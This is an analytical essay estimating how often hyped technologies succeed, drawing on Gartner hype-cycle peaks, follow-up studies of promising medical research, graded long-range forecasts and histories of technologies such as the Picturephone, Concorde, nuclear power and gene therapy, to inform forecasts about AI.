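A researcher who counts after 15 years finds that 10% have succeeded, and one who counts after 20 years finds 20%. The true 40% appears only after 30 years. If the first researcher calls everything else a failure, they report a failure rate of 90% when the real one is 60%. If success took the five to eight years that Linden and Fenn considered normal, a count after ten years would miss almost none of the successes. How much censoring matters therefore depends on how long success takes, which nobody has measured well.

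### The most hyped technology of each year

We can avoid the question of why technologies leave the emerging-technology chart by looking at the one at the top in each year from 2000 to 2018 and checking what had become of it by 2026. These technologies are a better comparison for AI than the whole chart, because most entries never attracted nearly as much attention as AI has, while those at the top came closer.

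Routley's article on the yearly peaks discusses mobile commerce, microblogging, cloud computing, e-readers, 3D printing and NFC payments, in which a shopper holds a phone or card near a reader. CIO Wiki names business process management suites, which companies use to map and automate their procedures, as the peak for 2005. Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2006* puts Web 2.0, websites built around what their users contribute, at the peak that year. IndustryWeek's *Cloud Computing at Peak of its 'Hype Cycle'* covers 2009, and MediaBUZZ's *Gartner's 2011 Hype Cycle Special Report* puts private cloud computing, in which a company keeps a cloud system to itself, at the peak by 2011.

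Press puts big data at the peak in 2013 and the Internet of Things (everyday objects and machines connected to the internet) in 2014. *The most hyped emerging technology of 2015* (Korosec, 2015) reported that autonomous vehicles followed in 2015. Bushell-Embling puts machine learning at the peak in 2016, and Tech in Japan's *Gartner Hype Cycle 2019*, a weaker source, puts it there again in 2017, along with deep learning. City AM's *Flying cars, AI and blockchain* called digital twins, virtual copies of physical things that update in real time, the most over-hyped technology of 2018.

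The sample has 14 technologies rather than 19 because machine learning appears in two years but is counted once, and some years have no entry. Only mobile commerce comes from before 2005, so the sample barely covers the years around the dotcom crash.

Under the lenient rule, a technology succeeds if people or companies ordinarily use it in 2026, even in a much smaller role than its promoters expected. This test is slightly easier to pass than one of lasting use, because the recent entries have not had decades to fade. The strict rule requires a broad economic effect. These judgements are disputable, so each includes a reason.

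| Technology | At the top | Lenient | Strict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile commerce | Early 2000s | Yes | Yes | Changed retail, banking and travel once smartphones arrived |
| Business process management suites | 2005 | Yes | No | Established in large companies, with modest effects |
| Web 2.0 | 2006 | Yes | Yes | The name died, but users' contributions reshaped media, advertising and retail |
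| Microblogging | About 2008 | Yes | No | Large effect on news and politics, less on other industries |
| Cloud computing | 2009 | Yes | Yes | Companies in most industries rent computing power |
| E-readers | About 2009 | Yes | No | Many people own one, but printed books survived |
| Private cloud computing | 2011 | Yes | No | One of several ways for a company to run its systems |
| NFC payments | About 2011 | Yes | No | Changed how people pay more than how industries work |
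| 3D printing | 2012 | Yes | No | Makes prototypes and special parts, but few homes have a printer |
| Big data | 2013 | Yes | Yes | Routine in finance, retail, advertising and elsewhere |
| Internet of Things | 2014 | Yes | No | Connected devices are common, but most firms work much as before |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2015 | No | No | Driverless taxis serve some cities, but nearly all cars need a driver |
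| Machine learning | 2016 and 2017 | Yes | Yes | In use across most industries |
| Digital twins | 2018 | Yes | No | Useful mainly in engineering and manufacturing |

The success rate is 93% (13 of 14) under the lenient rule and 36% (5 of 14) under the strict one.

Anyone applying these rates to AI has to exclude machine learning, one of the successes. It is the main method of today's AI, so counting it as a precedent for AI's success would be circular. Without it, the rates are 12 out of 13 (92%) and 4 out of 13 (31%).

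The lenient rate hardly depends on judgement. It counts only autonomous vehicles as a failure, and even that may be temporary. When they reached the top in 2015, Gartner (2015) called them "still embryonic", and Korosec reported Gartner's estimate that mainstream adoption was five to ten years away. That period has passed, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and counting this as ordinary use would raise the lenient rate to 100%.

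The strict rate is much less certain. Someone more impressed by microblogging, NFC payments and the Internet of Things could promote all three, which would raise the rate to 7 out of 13, or 54%. A sceptic could demote Web 2.0 and big data because the labels were so loose that almost any later success on the internet would have vindicated them. That would lower the rate to 2 out of 13, or 15%. Even if everyone agreed on the classifications, sampling error with only 13 cases means the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 58%.

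Routley picked technologies to illustrate success and disappointment, which might also have skewed the count, but the effect is small. Without the five technologies that come from Routley alone (mobile commerce, microblogging, e-readers, 3D printing and NFC payments), and still without machine learning, the strict rate is 3 out of 8, or 38%.

A lenient rate above 90% is surprisingly high compared with Raskino's estimate that about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau. This may be partly because a technology rarely gets to the very top of the chart unless many companies can already try some version of it. Gartner's clients are also mostly interested in information technology, which is cheap to adapt to another use when the first one disappoints, unlike a supersonic airliner that loses money.

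But much of the difference probably comes from the breadth of the labels. Something as broad as "big data" is unlikely to disappear completely, and narrower entries just below the top did worse. The technologies at the peak in 2010 included 3D televisions, which the major manufacturers stopped making within seven years. ITmedia's *ガートナー「先進テクノロジのハイプ・サイクル2018」公表* (2018) reported that digital twins shared that year's peak with carbon nanotubes, and The Economist later listed carbon nanotubes among the technologies that had not come back. Choosing a different top entry in either year could have added a clear failure. AI is at least as broad a label as big data, so it will very likely survive in some form, but that does little to settle whether it will be transformative.

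None of the 13 technologies has transformed society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even if one in five such technologies eventually transformed society that much, a sample of 13 would still include none about 5% of the time. Most of the 13 have also had less than twenty years to have such an effect.

### What an adequate count would need

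A better count could start from the complete 2005 and 2006 charts, which had 44 and 36 entries. Using every entry would fix the list, so nobody would have to choose which technology was really on top, and it would include the many entries that nobody remembers.

The researchers would have to write down the test for each level of success before looking anything up. For a broad economic effect, they might require that most large firms in at least five industries use the technology for something they would struggle to do without it. Any threshold is arbitrary, but readers could see this one and try another. Two people should classify every entry separately and publish the cases they disagreed on, since the strict rate above can more than triple depending on who classifies the entries.

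Every technology would also need the same follow-up period, so that old entries don't get more time to succeed than recent ones. Twenty years would be long enough for customer relationship management and mobile commerce, though not for everything in Raskino's range. Finally, the researchers would need a rule for renamed entries, for example that a technology continues under a new name if the same basic method still does the same job. Entries that merge would count once, and a technology that lost to a rival would count as a failure even if the rival succeeded.

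The two charts overlap, but if they yielded 60 distinct technologies, the margin of error on a rate of one third would be about 12 percentage points. In 2026, the long follow-up rules out every chart after 2006, so cloud computing, big data and deep neural networks would all be too recent to include.

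## Scientific promises and market forecasts checked decades later

Medical researchers have already done a count close to this design. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) identified 101 articles, published in six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, which clearly stated that the technology under study promised a new therapy or means of prevention. They then checked what had become of each promise by October 2002.

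Cases enter this count because a journal article made a promise, which makes the count stronger than one based on Gartner's charts, where technologies can be dropped to make room for newer ones. Hindsight can't change a promise printed in 1981, and the case stays in the denominator even if the whole field forgets about it. The rule leaves out promises that scientists made elsewhere, such as to newspapers or investors, and someone has to decide how clear a promise must be. But anyone who doubts those decisions can repeat the exercise with the same journals.

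### From laboratory to clinic

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the new treatment, is the standard test of whether a treatment works. By October 2002, researchers had published at least one such trial for 27 of the 101 technologies, and 19 of those had at least one favourable result. Five had a licence for clinical use, but doctors were using only one extensively for its licensed purpose.

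| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number | Share of all 101 | 95% interval | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 19–36% | 27% |
| Favourable randomised trial | 19 | 19% | 12–28% | 70% |
| Licensed | 5 | 5% | 2–11% | 26% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% | 0.2–5% | 20% |

The intervals treat the 101 articles as a sample of all similar promises and show how far chance alone could have moved each share. The textbook method of adding and subtracting a margin breaks down when successes are rare. For 1 success in 101 it gives a range from about −1% to 3%, and a negative success rate is impossible. The table uses the Wilson interval instead, which includes every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably unsurprising. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95%, its two ends are

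$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Because the study found only one success, the true rate of extensive use could be anywhere from one in 500 to one in 20. "Below about 5%" is therefore probably a better summary of the result than "1%".

The intervals don't account for the choice of test for success, which matters at least as much. The same 101 articles have a success rate of 19% if a favourable trial is enough and 1% if success means extensive use. Even extensive use, which amounts to something like lasting use, is a fairly low bar compared with claims about AI. Nobody checked whether any of these technologies changed the way many industries work.

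As the last column shows, nearly three-quarters of the technologies never reached a randomised trial. Most of those that did had favourable results, but only about a quarter of the technologies with favourable results were licensed.

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) gives a reason to expect the second of these losses. Suppose researchers run small trials of 110 treatments, of which 10 work. A small trial might have only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, so 2 of the 10 pass. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of passing by luck, 5 of the other 100 also pass. Only 2 of the 7 favourable results are then genuine, even without any bias in how researchers run or report their trials.

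The promises that never reached a trial are harder to interpret. Ioannidis cites a review of 1,026 treatments for acute stroke tested in animals. Those later tested in humans had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that weren't. If the same was true of the 101 promises, some of the 74 without a trial were as good as those that got one, and researchers' poor choices about what to pursue explain part of the failure rate.

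Censoring is a smaller problem here than in the counts from Gartner's charts, because the most recent articles were followed for almost 19 years and the oldest for nearly 24. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to be tested in humans later. A few of the 14 technologies with a favourable trial but no licence may have gained one after 2002. If all 14 had, the licensed share would have risen to 19%, but it could not have risen much further without new trials.

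Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of human testing. When an article had an author who worked in industry, testing came about eight times as fast (95% interval: 3 to 19 times). Companies may have sped up the work or joined projects that were already close to a usable product, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Breakthroughs in cancer research

Waters and Prasad (2021) did something similar for cancer in *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* They searched a medical database for cancer articles from 1999 to 2009 that used the words "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough", and kept the 88 about treatments or preventives that were still experimental. By June 2020, doctors had adopted the therapies in 17 of them, or 19%.

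Several of the 88 articles concerned the same therapy, so they contained only 70 distinct claims. Counting claims is better than counting articles, because three articles about one vaccine all have the same outcome. Of the 70 claims, 12 (17%) were adopted, with an interval from 10% to 28%.

The 19% for cancer is not directly comparable to the 19% in the table above, which is for favourable trials. The closer comparison is with licensing, where the earlier rate was 5%, with an interval from 2% to 11%, so cancer promises seem to have done about three times as well. They did not have more time to succeed. Waters and Prasad give a median follow-up of 15 years for their own study and 12 for the earlier one, but the earlier study's dates imply at least 18.

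Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. The cancer search included reviews, commentaries and early human trials, so some of its "promises" concerned drugs that were already close to approval. In five of the 17 successes, approval came less than a year after the article. One of those articles was a news item about a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, published about eight months before regulators approved such a vaccine. Without those five, the success rate by article falls from 19% to 14% (12 of 83), though a fair correction would also remove any failures that were equally far along.

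Waters and Prasad also matched promises to drugs generously. They counted a 2007 article about immunotherapy for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs, as a success because of the drug bevacizumab. But elsewhere in the same table, they list bevacizumab as an example of a different approach, blocking the growth of blood vessels. A stricter reader would count the immunotherapy promise as a failure, even though there was a new drug for the disease.

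As in the earlier study, the success rate is lower under a stricter test. Regulators approved most of the adopted therapies on indirect measures, such as how long a tumour took to start growing again. Only 8 of the 88 articles (9%, with an interval from 5% to 17%) led to a therapy that helped patients live longer. The median gain was 2.8 months, presumably less than most readers expected from the word "breakthrough".

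### Forecasts of new products and markets

Medical promises concern whether a treatment will work, but market forecasts usually predict whether people will buy a product, so they can fail even when the product works. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, examined forecasts of growth markets with Conrad Berenson in 1986. He then published the best-known collection of failed forecasts in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. Schnaars surveyed dozens of sources from the 1960s onward, including corporate studies and the business press, and concluded that only about 20% of the forecasts were accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book.

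Most of the rest were far off. In 1972, forecasters expected Goodyear's moving walkways to be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. DuPont's Corfam, a synthetic leather, failed as foreign competition overwhelmed American shoemakers. Schnaars concluded that forecasters were too enamored with the technology and neglected basic questions, such as who the customers were and whether the benefit justified the price. The 20% figure is a round number, and a book about mistakes tends to include memorable ones, so it deserves less weight than the counts of medical articles. It is still a useful warning about forecasts that include a market size.

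Other studies have reported higher success rates. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true, even counting those still on their way to coming true. General technical expertise helped very little, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change.

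The forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, have been graded more than once, and the results depend heavily on the grader. The book listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade every item. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that the panel judged about 45% accurate. The most accurate forecasts included pervasive business use of computers, and the least accurate included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

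Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. If they meant that they expected about that share to come true, as Muehlhauser is inclined to think, they were badly overconfident. Anyone who treats a forecast's stated confidence as evidence should discount it heavily.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) assessed 32 checkable forecasts from *The Year 2000* and found 12 correct, or 38%. The forecasts were not limited to technology, and each counted as correct only if the event happened close to its predicted date. Schnaars also drew on *The Year 2000*, and the Monitor's reviewer quoted that book's hibernation forecast as an example of how badly such predictions could fail.

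The range is wider still for individual futurists. Luu, in a blog post on futurists' predictions, puts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right. Wells may have been a much better forecaster, but "at least partly right" is also a much easier test to pass.

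The difficulty of the forecasts also matters. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that the magazine's yearly outlooks, which looked only one year ahead, got the general direction of an industry right 80% of the time. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that old forecasts seldom come with a baseline, such as the result of a simple extrapolation. Without one, a score of 45% could reflect poor judgement on easy questions or excellent judgement on hard ones.

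Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then a chess computer could beat any human, but the forecasters didn't say what they meant by IQ, so we can't tell whether that fulfils the forecast.

### Late or wrong

A forecast can fail because the thing it describes never happens or because it happens at another time. A base rate for whether a technology will ever matter should count a late success as a success, but a base rate for an investor who needs a return within ten years should not.

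Mullins's study makes it possible to separate them. The team took forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. A forecast with a single target date counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins's tables imply the following split.

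| Outcome of the forecast | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happened within the allowed window | 152 | 35% |
| Happened outside the window | 96 | 22% |
| Had not happened | 187 | 43% |

About a third of the failed forecasts (96 of 283) were wrong only about timing. Counting these early and late arrivals as successes raises the success rate from 35% to 57%. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, so these proportions are only a rough guide to technology. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 37% came true on time (interval 29% to 45%), nearly the same rate as the rest.

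Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early, and *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reported the same for an earlier set of forecasts. Mullins could measure timing errors only for events that had happened by 2018, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the common view that technologists are too optimistic about dates. A 1967 forecast that comes true in 2040 will turn out to have been far too optimistic, but it can't enter the average until then. If any of the remaining forecasts eventually come true, the full set will lean further towards optimism than the forecasts Mullins measured.

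Some of the forecasts that *Megamistakes* counted as failures have since come true. In 1989 the Monitor's reviewer asked what had happened to picture telephones and interactive television, and made fun of a forecast of robots that mow lawns. Video calls are now routine, people choose what to watch on demand, and garden shops sell robot mowers. The same set of forecasts included artificial moons to light cities at night, which are no closer to being built.

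Even the late successes usually arrived in a different form. *Technological predictions* (Wang) collects examples such as video calling, predicted in 1940, and driving without a map, predicted in 1967. In a 1938 forecast, radio would deliver the newspaper to a machine in the home every morning, with only some technical details left to perfect. People now read newspapers electronically, but the radio machine played no part in that. The forecasters correctly predicted what people would want but got the date and the method wrong, so whether their forecasts count as correct depends on whether "technology" means the service or the device.

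Some scientific promises fail because the original finding was mistaken, and more time won't change that. In 1994 the cover of Nature announced the discovery of a gene for osteoporosis. The researchers believed that variants of the gene explained 75% of the inherited differences in bone density. Ioannidis recounts that a study about a hundred times as large later found no association, and that the variants explained less than 1%. Treating such cases as undecided in the hope of a late recovery makes the eventual success rate look higher than it can be.

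### How AI's position differs

It would be a mistake to apply the 5% or 1% success rates of the 101 medical promises to whether people will still be using AI in thirty years, because AI has already passed the stages at which most of those promises failed. Medical promises like these rest on a single finding, which may be false or may not carry over from mice to people. AI doesn't depend on any one result in that way, and anyone can check that it does something by using it. A new drug also needs a licence before doctors can prescribe it, while most software can go on sale as soon as it runs.

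The nearest medical counterpart to AI's situation is the last step in the first table, from availability to extensive use. One of the five licensed treatments reached extensive use. The Wilson interval for 1 in 5 runs from 4% to 62%, too wide to be of much help.

Because AI products don't need a licence, their adoption is also weaker evidence of benefit than a drug's. Even of the 17 cancer therapies that passed regulators' tests, fewer than half prolonged patients' lives. Companies can adopt an AI product before anyone has measured its value to them, so AI could be widely used and still bring small benefits.

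The forecasting studies are closer to the AI case, and their results for computing are encouraging. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, well above the share in any other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though their data didn't explain why. Steady improvement in computer hardware may have made these fields easier to predict. If so, forecasts about AI should also be more accurate as long as AI keeps improving steadily.

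But Wise found that Americans had predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. Claims that AI will transform society are mostly claims about effects. Kahn and Wiener's forecast that businesses everywhere would use computers was one of their best, but someone could have made it in 1967 and still been completely wrong about how computers would affect wages, employment or economic growth.

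## Histories of abandoned, sidelined and revived technologies

Counting the hyped technologies that faded gives a base rate but doesn't explain why they faded. A forecaster needs that explanation to judge whether the rate applies to a new case. If most faded because few people wanted them, for example, their record is a poor guide to a technology that people already use every day. Historians study individual technologies closely enough to find out why they faded and what people believed about them at the time.

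### Why the record favours winners

In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian of technology David Edgerton (2008) complains that most histories of invention describe the early years of a few technologies that later became important. He wants historians to cover everything that people invented in a given period, whatever became of it. Most inventions never find a use, and many that reach the market fail there, so a history that leaves them out can't be used to estimate how often inventions succeed. Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, makes a similar complaint about academic research generally, and counts late delivery and poor economics as failures, as well as machines that don't work.

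Edgerton also distrusts the list of winners. Economists who write about "general-purpose technologies" usually name steam power, electricity and information technology. Edgerton asks why they choose the steam engine rather than heat engines in general, which would add petrol engines, diesels and turbines, and where electricity ends and information technology begins if electricity includes radio and television. The usual lists closely resemble what promoters were claiming long before anyone could study the effects, so publicity may have shaped them more than measurement did.

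Edgerton quotes an analyst who wrote in 1948 that the world had already gone through three industrial revolutions, the first based on iron, steam and textiles and the latest on electricity, automatic machinery and air transport. The analyst expected atomic energy and supersonic flight to bring a fourth, "even more staggering" one. The analyst cited past successes much like those people now cite for AI, but they did not help the analyst predict which technologies would succeed next.

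Even a successful technology can seem more important than it was, because people would have used something else without it. Economic historians therefore measure a technology's importance against the best alternative. Robert Fogel compared American railways with canals and horse-drawn wagons. According to Edgerton, Fogel roughly estimated that railways had added less than 5% to the output of the US economy by 1890. In an economy growing at 4% a year, that is about 15 months of growth.

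Critics answered that railways also stimulated engineering, steelmaking and the telegraph, effects that a comparison of transport costs leaves out. The objection is fair, but Edgerton thinks people rarely check such claims about spin-offs. Popular accounts credit the American space programme with Teflon, for instance, although DuPont invented it in 1938 and a French company launched a non-stick pan in 1956. Fogel's test is harder to pass than the strict rule applied above to the most hyped technology of each year, which required only that a technology had changed many industries. Some of the five technologies that met that rule might fail Fogel's test.

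In *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, Graeme Gooday (1998) argues that failure is a judgement people make about a technology, not a property of the machine. They judge by their own standards of success, and their expectations, skills and resources differ. Other people can later reopen the judgement. Some historians instead treat failure as a disease that separates bad technologies from good ones, while others treat it as a normal step towards later success.

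Anyone calculating a base rate has to specify whose expectations they are using, and as of what date. An engineer, an investor and a passenger could reasonably reach different verdicts on Concorde, and any of these verdicts could go into a count as long as its test is stated.

In *Invention and Innovation* (2023), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil sorts disappointing inventions into three groups and gives each a chapter. The first covers leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT, and the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators, which people welcomed and later regretted. The second covers airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight, which were supposed to dominate and do not. The third covers inventions that people are still waiting for, such as travel through tubes with almost no air in them.

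Only the middle chapter covers technologies that faded, meaning that they lost attention without reaching their promised use. Leaded petrol reached its promised use all over the world, and governments banned it because it harmed people's health. Travel in vacuum tubes may yet arrive, so a careful count would treat it as undecided. Counting all nine technologies in Smil's book as failures would combine these three outcomes. The difference matters for a forecast about AI, because a technology that everyone adopts and later regrets has still been transformative.

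### Five technologies that fell short

The Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small television screen, worked, but hardly anybody wanted it. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and started commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. *The Picture of the Future*, an article in the company's research magazine, Bell Laboratories Record, predicted a "profound effect on communications." According to Digital Trends, AT&T spent about $500 million on the project and expected 50,000 sets in 25 cities by 1975 and a million by 1980. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, in Invention and Technology, puts the 1975 forecast at 100,000 sets. After a year of service, Pittsburgh had 33 sets.

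Part of the problem was that a picture telephone is useful only if other people have one. Pittsburgh had 33 sets, and few people would pay $160 a month to see at most 32 others. The number of possible connections among $n$ sets is $n(n-1)/2$, so 33 sets allowed 528, while a million would have allowed about 500 billion.

But the small network can't be the whole explanation, because even companies that had somebody to call mostly stopped calling. Pieuvre.ca's *Pourquoi le vidéophone n’a jamais décollé* (2017) reports that of 38 companies in a 1970 trial, only 12 were still using the system beyond their own building a year later. Before the Picturephone, Bell Labs' technical achievements had always ended up in successful products, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*. AT&T executives who used those achievements as their reference class would have put the chance of failure close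 to zero.

Video calls are now ordinary, though they run on phones and computers that people bought for other reasons. Before that happened, Invention and Technology concluded that face-to-face calling had only a modest market and that the early sceptics had been right. This illustrates Gooday's point that a verdict can change. NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure* goes further, crediting the Picturephone with preparing the way for its successors, though AT&T earned nothing from video calls in the 1970s. The Picturephone's influence is hard to test, since engineers with cheap cameras and fast internet connections would probably have thought of video calls anyway.

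Supersonic airliners also worked, but they cost too much to build and run. The Anglo-French Concorde first flew in 1969 and began carrying passengers in 1976, crossing the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but only British Airways and Air France flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. Edgerton recounts that airlines said they couldn't make a profit with Concorde even if they got it for nothing. The two national airlines paid almost nothing for theirs. British Airways later reported operating profits on its Concorde flights, but taxpayers had already paid for the development.

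Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned a lot of fuel, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The Boeing 747, in service from 1970, carried several times as many people at a much lower cost per seat. Most passengers preferred a cheaper ticket to a shorter flight. The American government had started its own supersonic airliner program, but Congress stopped paying for it in 1971.

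Concorde retired in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. An American company, Boom Supersonic, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and that June the US government ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Lifting the ban would open more routes to a new airliner but wouldn't lower the price of fuel. In the strategy+business interview *Technology and Its Discontents*, Edgerton said that inventions fail for a reason, and that people need to understand why Concorde failed before deciding whether to build another.

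Civil nuclear power is harder to classify, because it has been in heavy use for more than sixty years and still fell far short of its promise. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and was about 9% in 2024. Nuclear output reached a record of nearly 2,670 terawatt-hours in 2024, but this was barely more than in 2006, and the world's total electricity generation had grown by about 60% since then.

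American utilities had lost interest in nuclear power before the accidents that many people blame for its decline. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and reactors were taking longer to build and costing more. Edgerton describes Britain's second generation of reactors as enormously expensive. Forecasters put the loss, compared with building a different type of reactor, at around £2 billion in 1975 prices. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. Supporters of nuclear power attribute much of this cost to excessive regulation, critics attribute it to the technology, and the record of cost overruns is compatible with both views.

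Nuclear power easily reached one of the three levels of success, lasting use. It didn't have a broad economic effect because it changed only one industry, and the fourth industrial revolution forecast in 1948 never came. AI could more realistically disappoint in this way than through a lack of demand, as the Picturephone did. A lack of demand already looks unlikely, since Econofact notes that people and firms have adopted AI chatbots much faster than earlier computing innovations.

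Airships lost to airplanes. German companies were flying passengers in airships before the First World War, and by the late 1910s airships seemed to be the future of transportation, according to Yale Scientific's *Invention and Innovation*. In 1936 the Hindenburg made 17 round trips across the Atlantic and carried about 2,800 passengers. In May 1937 it caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died.

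Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) write in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a study of booms in technology shares, that the Hindenburg disaster halted interest in airships. It ended passenger service, but aeroplanes were about to do that anyway. After Charles Lindbergh's 1927 solo flight across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft businesses sold shares to the public. In 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the ocean in flying boats, which took about a day, compared with two or three for the Hindenburg. Aeroplanes also crashed often in the 1930s, but people kept flying in them. A safer gas would not have solved all of the airship's problems either. The US Navy's airship Akron used helium, which doesn't burn, but 73 people died when it went down in a storm in 1933.

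A few airships still fly, mostly for advertising and sightseeing. They were supposed to let ordinary travellers cross oceans by air, which aeroplanes now do on a much larger scale than people imagined in 1910.

Gene therapy faded and came back. In 1990 American doctors gave the first authorised treatment to a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. By 1995 the US National Institutes of Health was spending about $200 million a year on the field, but its advisers reported that no trial had yet clearly shown a benefit. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died of an immune reaction to the virus that carried the new gene. In French and British trials for another immune deficiency, gene therapy helped most of the 20 children treated, but five developed leukaemia because the virus had inserted the gene near others that can cause cancer. Many investors and researchers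 lost hope and left the field, and press coverage fell.

Researchers who stayed in gene therapy developed safer viruses for delivering genes. American regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and one for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in 2019. In 2023 they approved the first treatment that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. By the end of 2024, regulators around the world had approved more than 30 gene therapies, including those that alter a patient's cells outside the body.

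Approval doesn't guarantee use, however. Glybera, which in 2012 became the first gene therapy approved by European regulators, had one paying patient before its maker withdrew it five years later. The 2019 treatment went on sale at $2.1 million a patient. So far, most approved gene therapies are for rare diseases or certain blood cancers, a much narrower range than promoters had in mind in the early 1990s.

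Electric cars made a bigger comeback. Edgerton points out that they dominated in Chicago in the early 20th century and made up around 20% of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918, before petrol cars displaced them. In 2024 more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide were electric. As with gene therapy and video calls, people still wanted what the technology offered, and a particular obstacle was eventually reduced, in this case the cost and capacity of batteries. Airships have no such obstacle to remove, because aeroplanes do their job better. A forecaster can therefore ask what stopped a faded technology and whether anyone is making progress on that obstacle. Identifying the obstacle isn't enough to predict when the technology will return, though, since someone who correctly blamed batteries in 1920 would have waited about ninety years.

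### Whether a financial crash marks a technology that fades

Two of the best-known stock-market crashes happened to technologies that went on to spread faster than before, so a crash does not prove that a technology was mostly hype, although people often assume it does. A crash is not the deciding factor in any of these histories.

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Promoters abandoned roughly a third of the lines Parliament had authorised, but the network still grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000 over those five years. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that, relative to the British economy of the time, the railway bubble was several times the size of the dotcom bubble.

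The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 77%, from 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,185 by September 2002, and took until 2018 to recover after inflation. But the number of people using the internet rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. The online toy shop eToys, which investors valued at $7.7 billion in February 2000 after a year with only $30 million in revenue, closed in March 2001. Its founder had predicted that the internet would ruin traditional toy retailers, and Toys "R" Us did collapse in 2018, but the companies that profited were general retailers such as Walmart and Amazon, which took its customers.

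Radio followed the same course. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading company in the field, rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch calculate that people who bought at the peak didn't get their money back until the 1960s, even with dividends. Yet the share of American homes with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. Goldfarb told Federal News Network about a woman who heard a radio in a department store in 1922 and saw at once that it would be useful, but didn't know which company's stock would make money, so she wrote to a newspaper to ask.

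Other booms leave much less behind. In 2021 people spent billions of dollars on NFTs, digital certificates of ownership recorded on a blockchain. Monthly trading fell by about 97% between January and September 2022, and most of the money had gone on the certificates, which were of no use to anyone else afterwards. DeLong's *Bubbles Productive and Unproductive* quotes the economist William Janeway on "productive bubbles", which fund potentially transformational technologies with unknowable returns and leave infrastructure behind. *The Bubble Triangle* (Quinn and Turner, 2020) connects bubbles in railways, bicycles, cars and fibre optics with technologies that proved transformative. Productive bubbles are easier to identify after the crash than before it, though investors can at least check what the money is buying.

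A crash in share prices can also harm a technology that later succeeds. In the first five months of 1882, new British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital, much of it to exploit the arc lamps of the American inventor Charles Brush. In mid-May, the main Brush company in London lost £600,000 of its market value in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that the crash, along with lobbying by gas companies, led Parliament to pass a restrictive law, and that London went without electric light well into the 1890s while Paris and New York had it.

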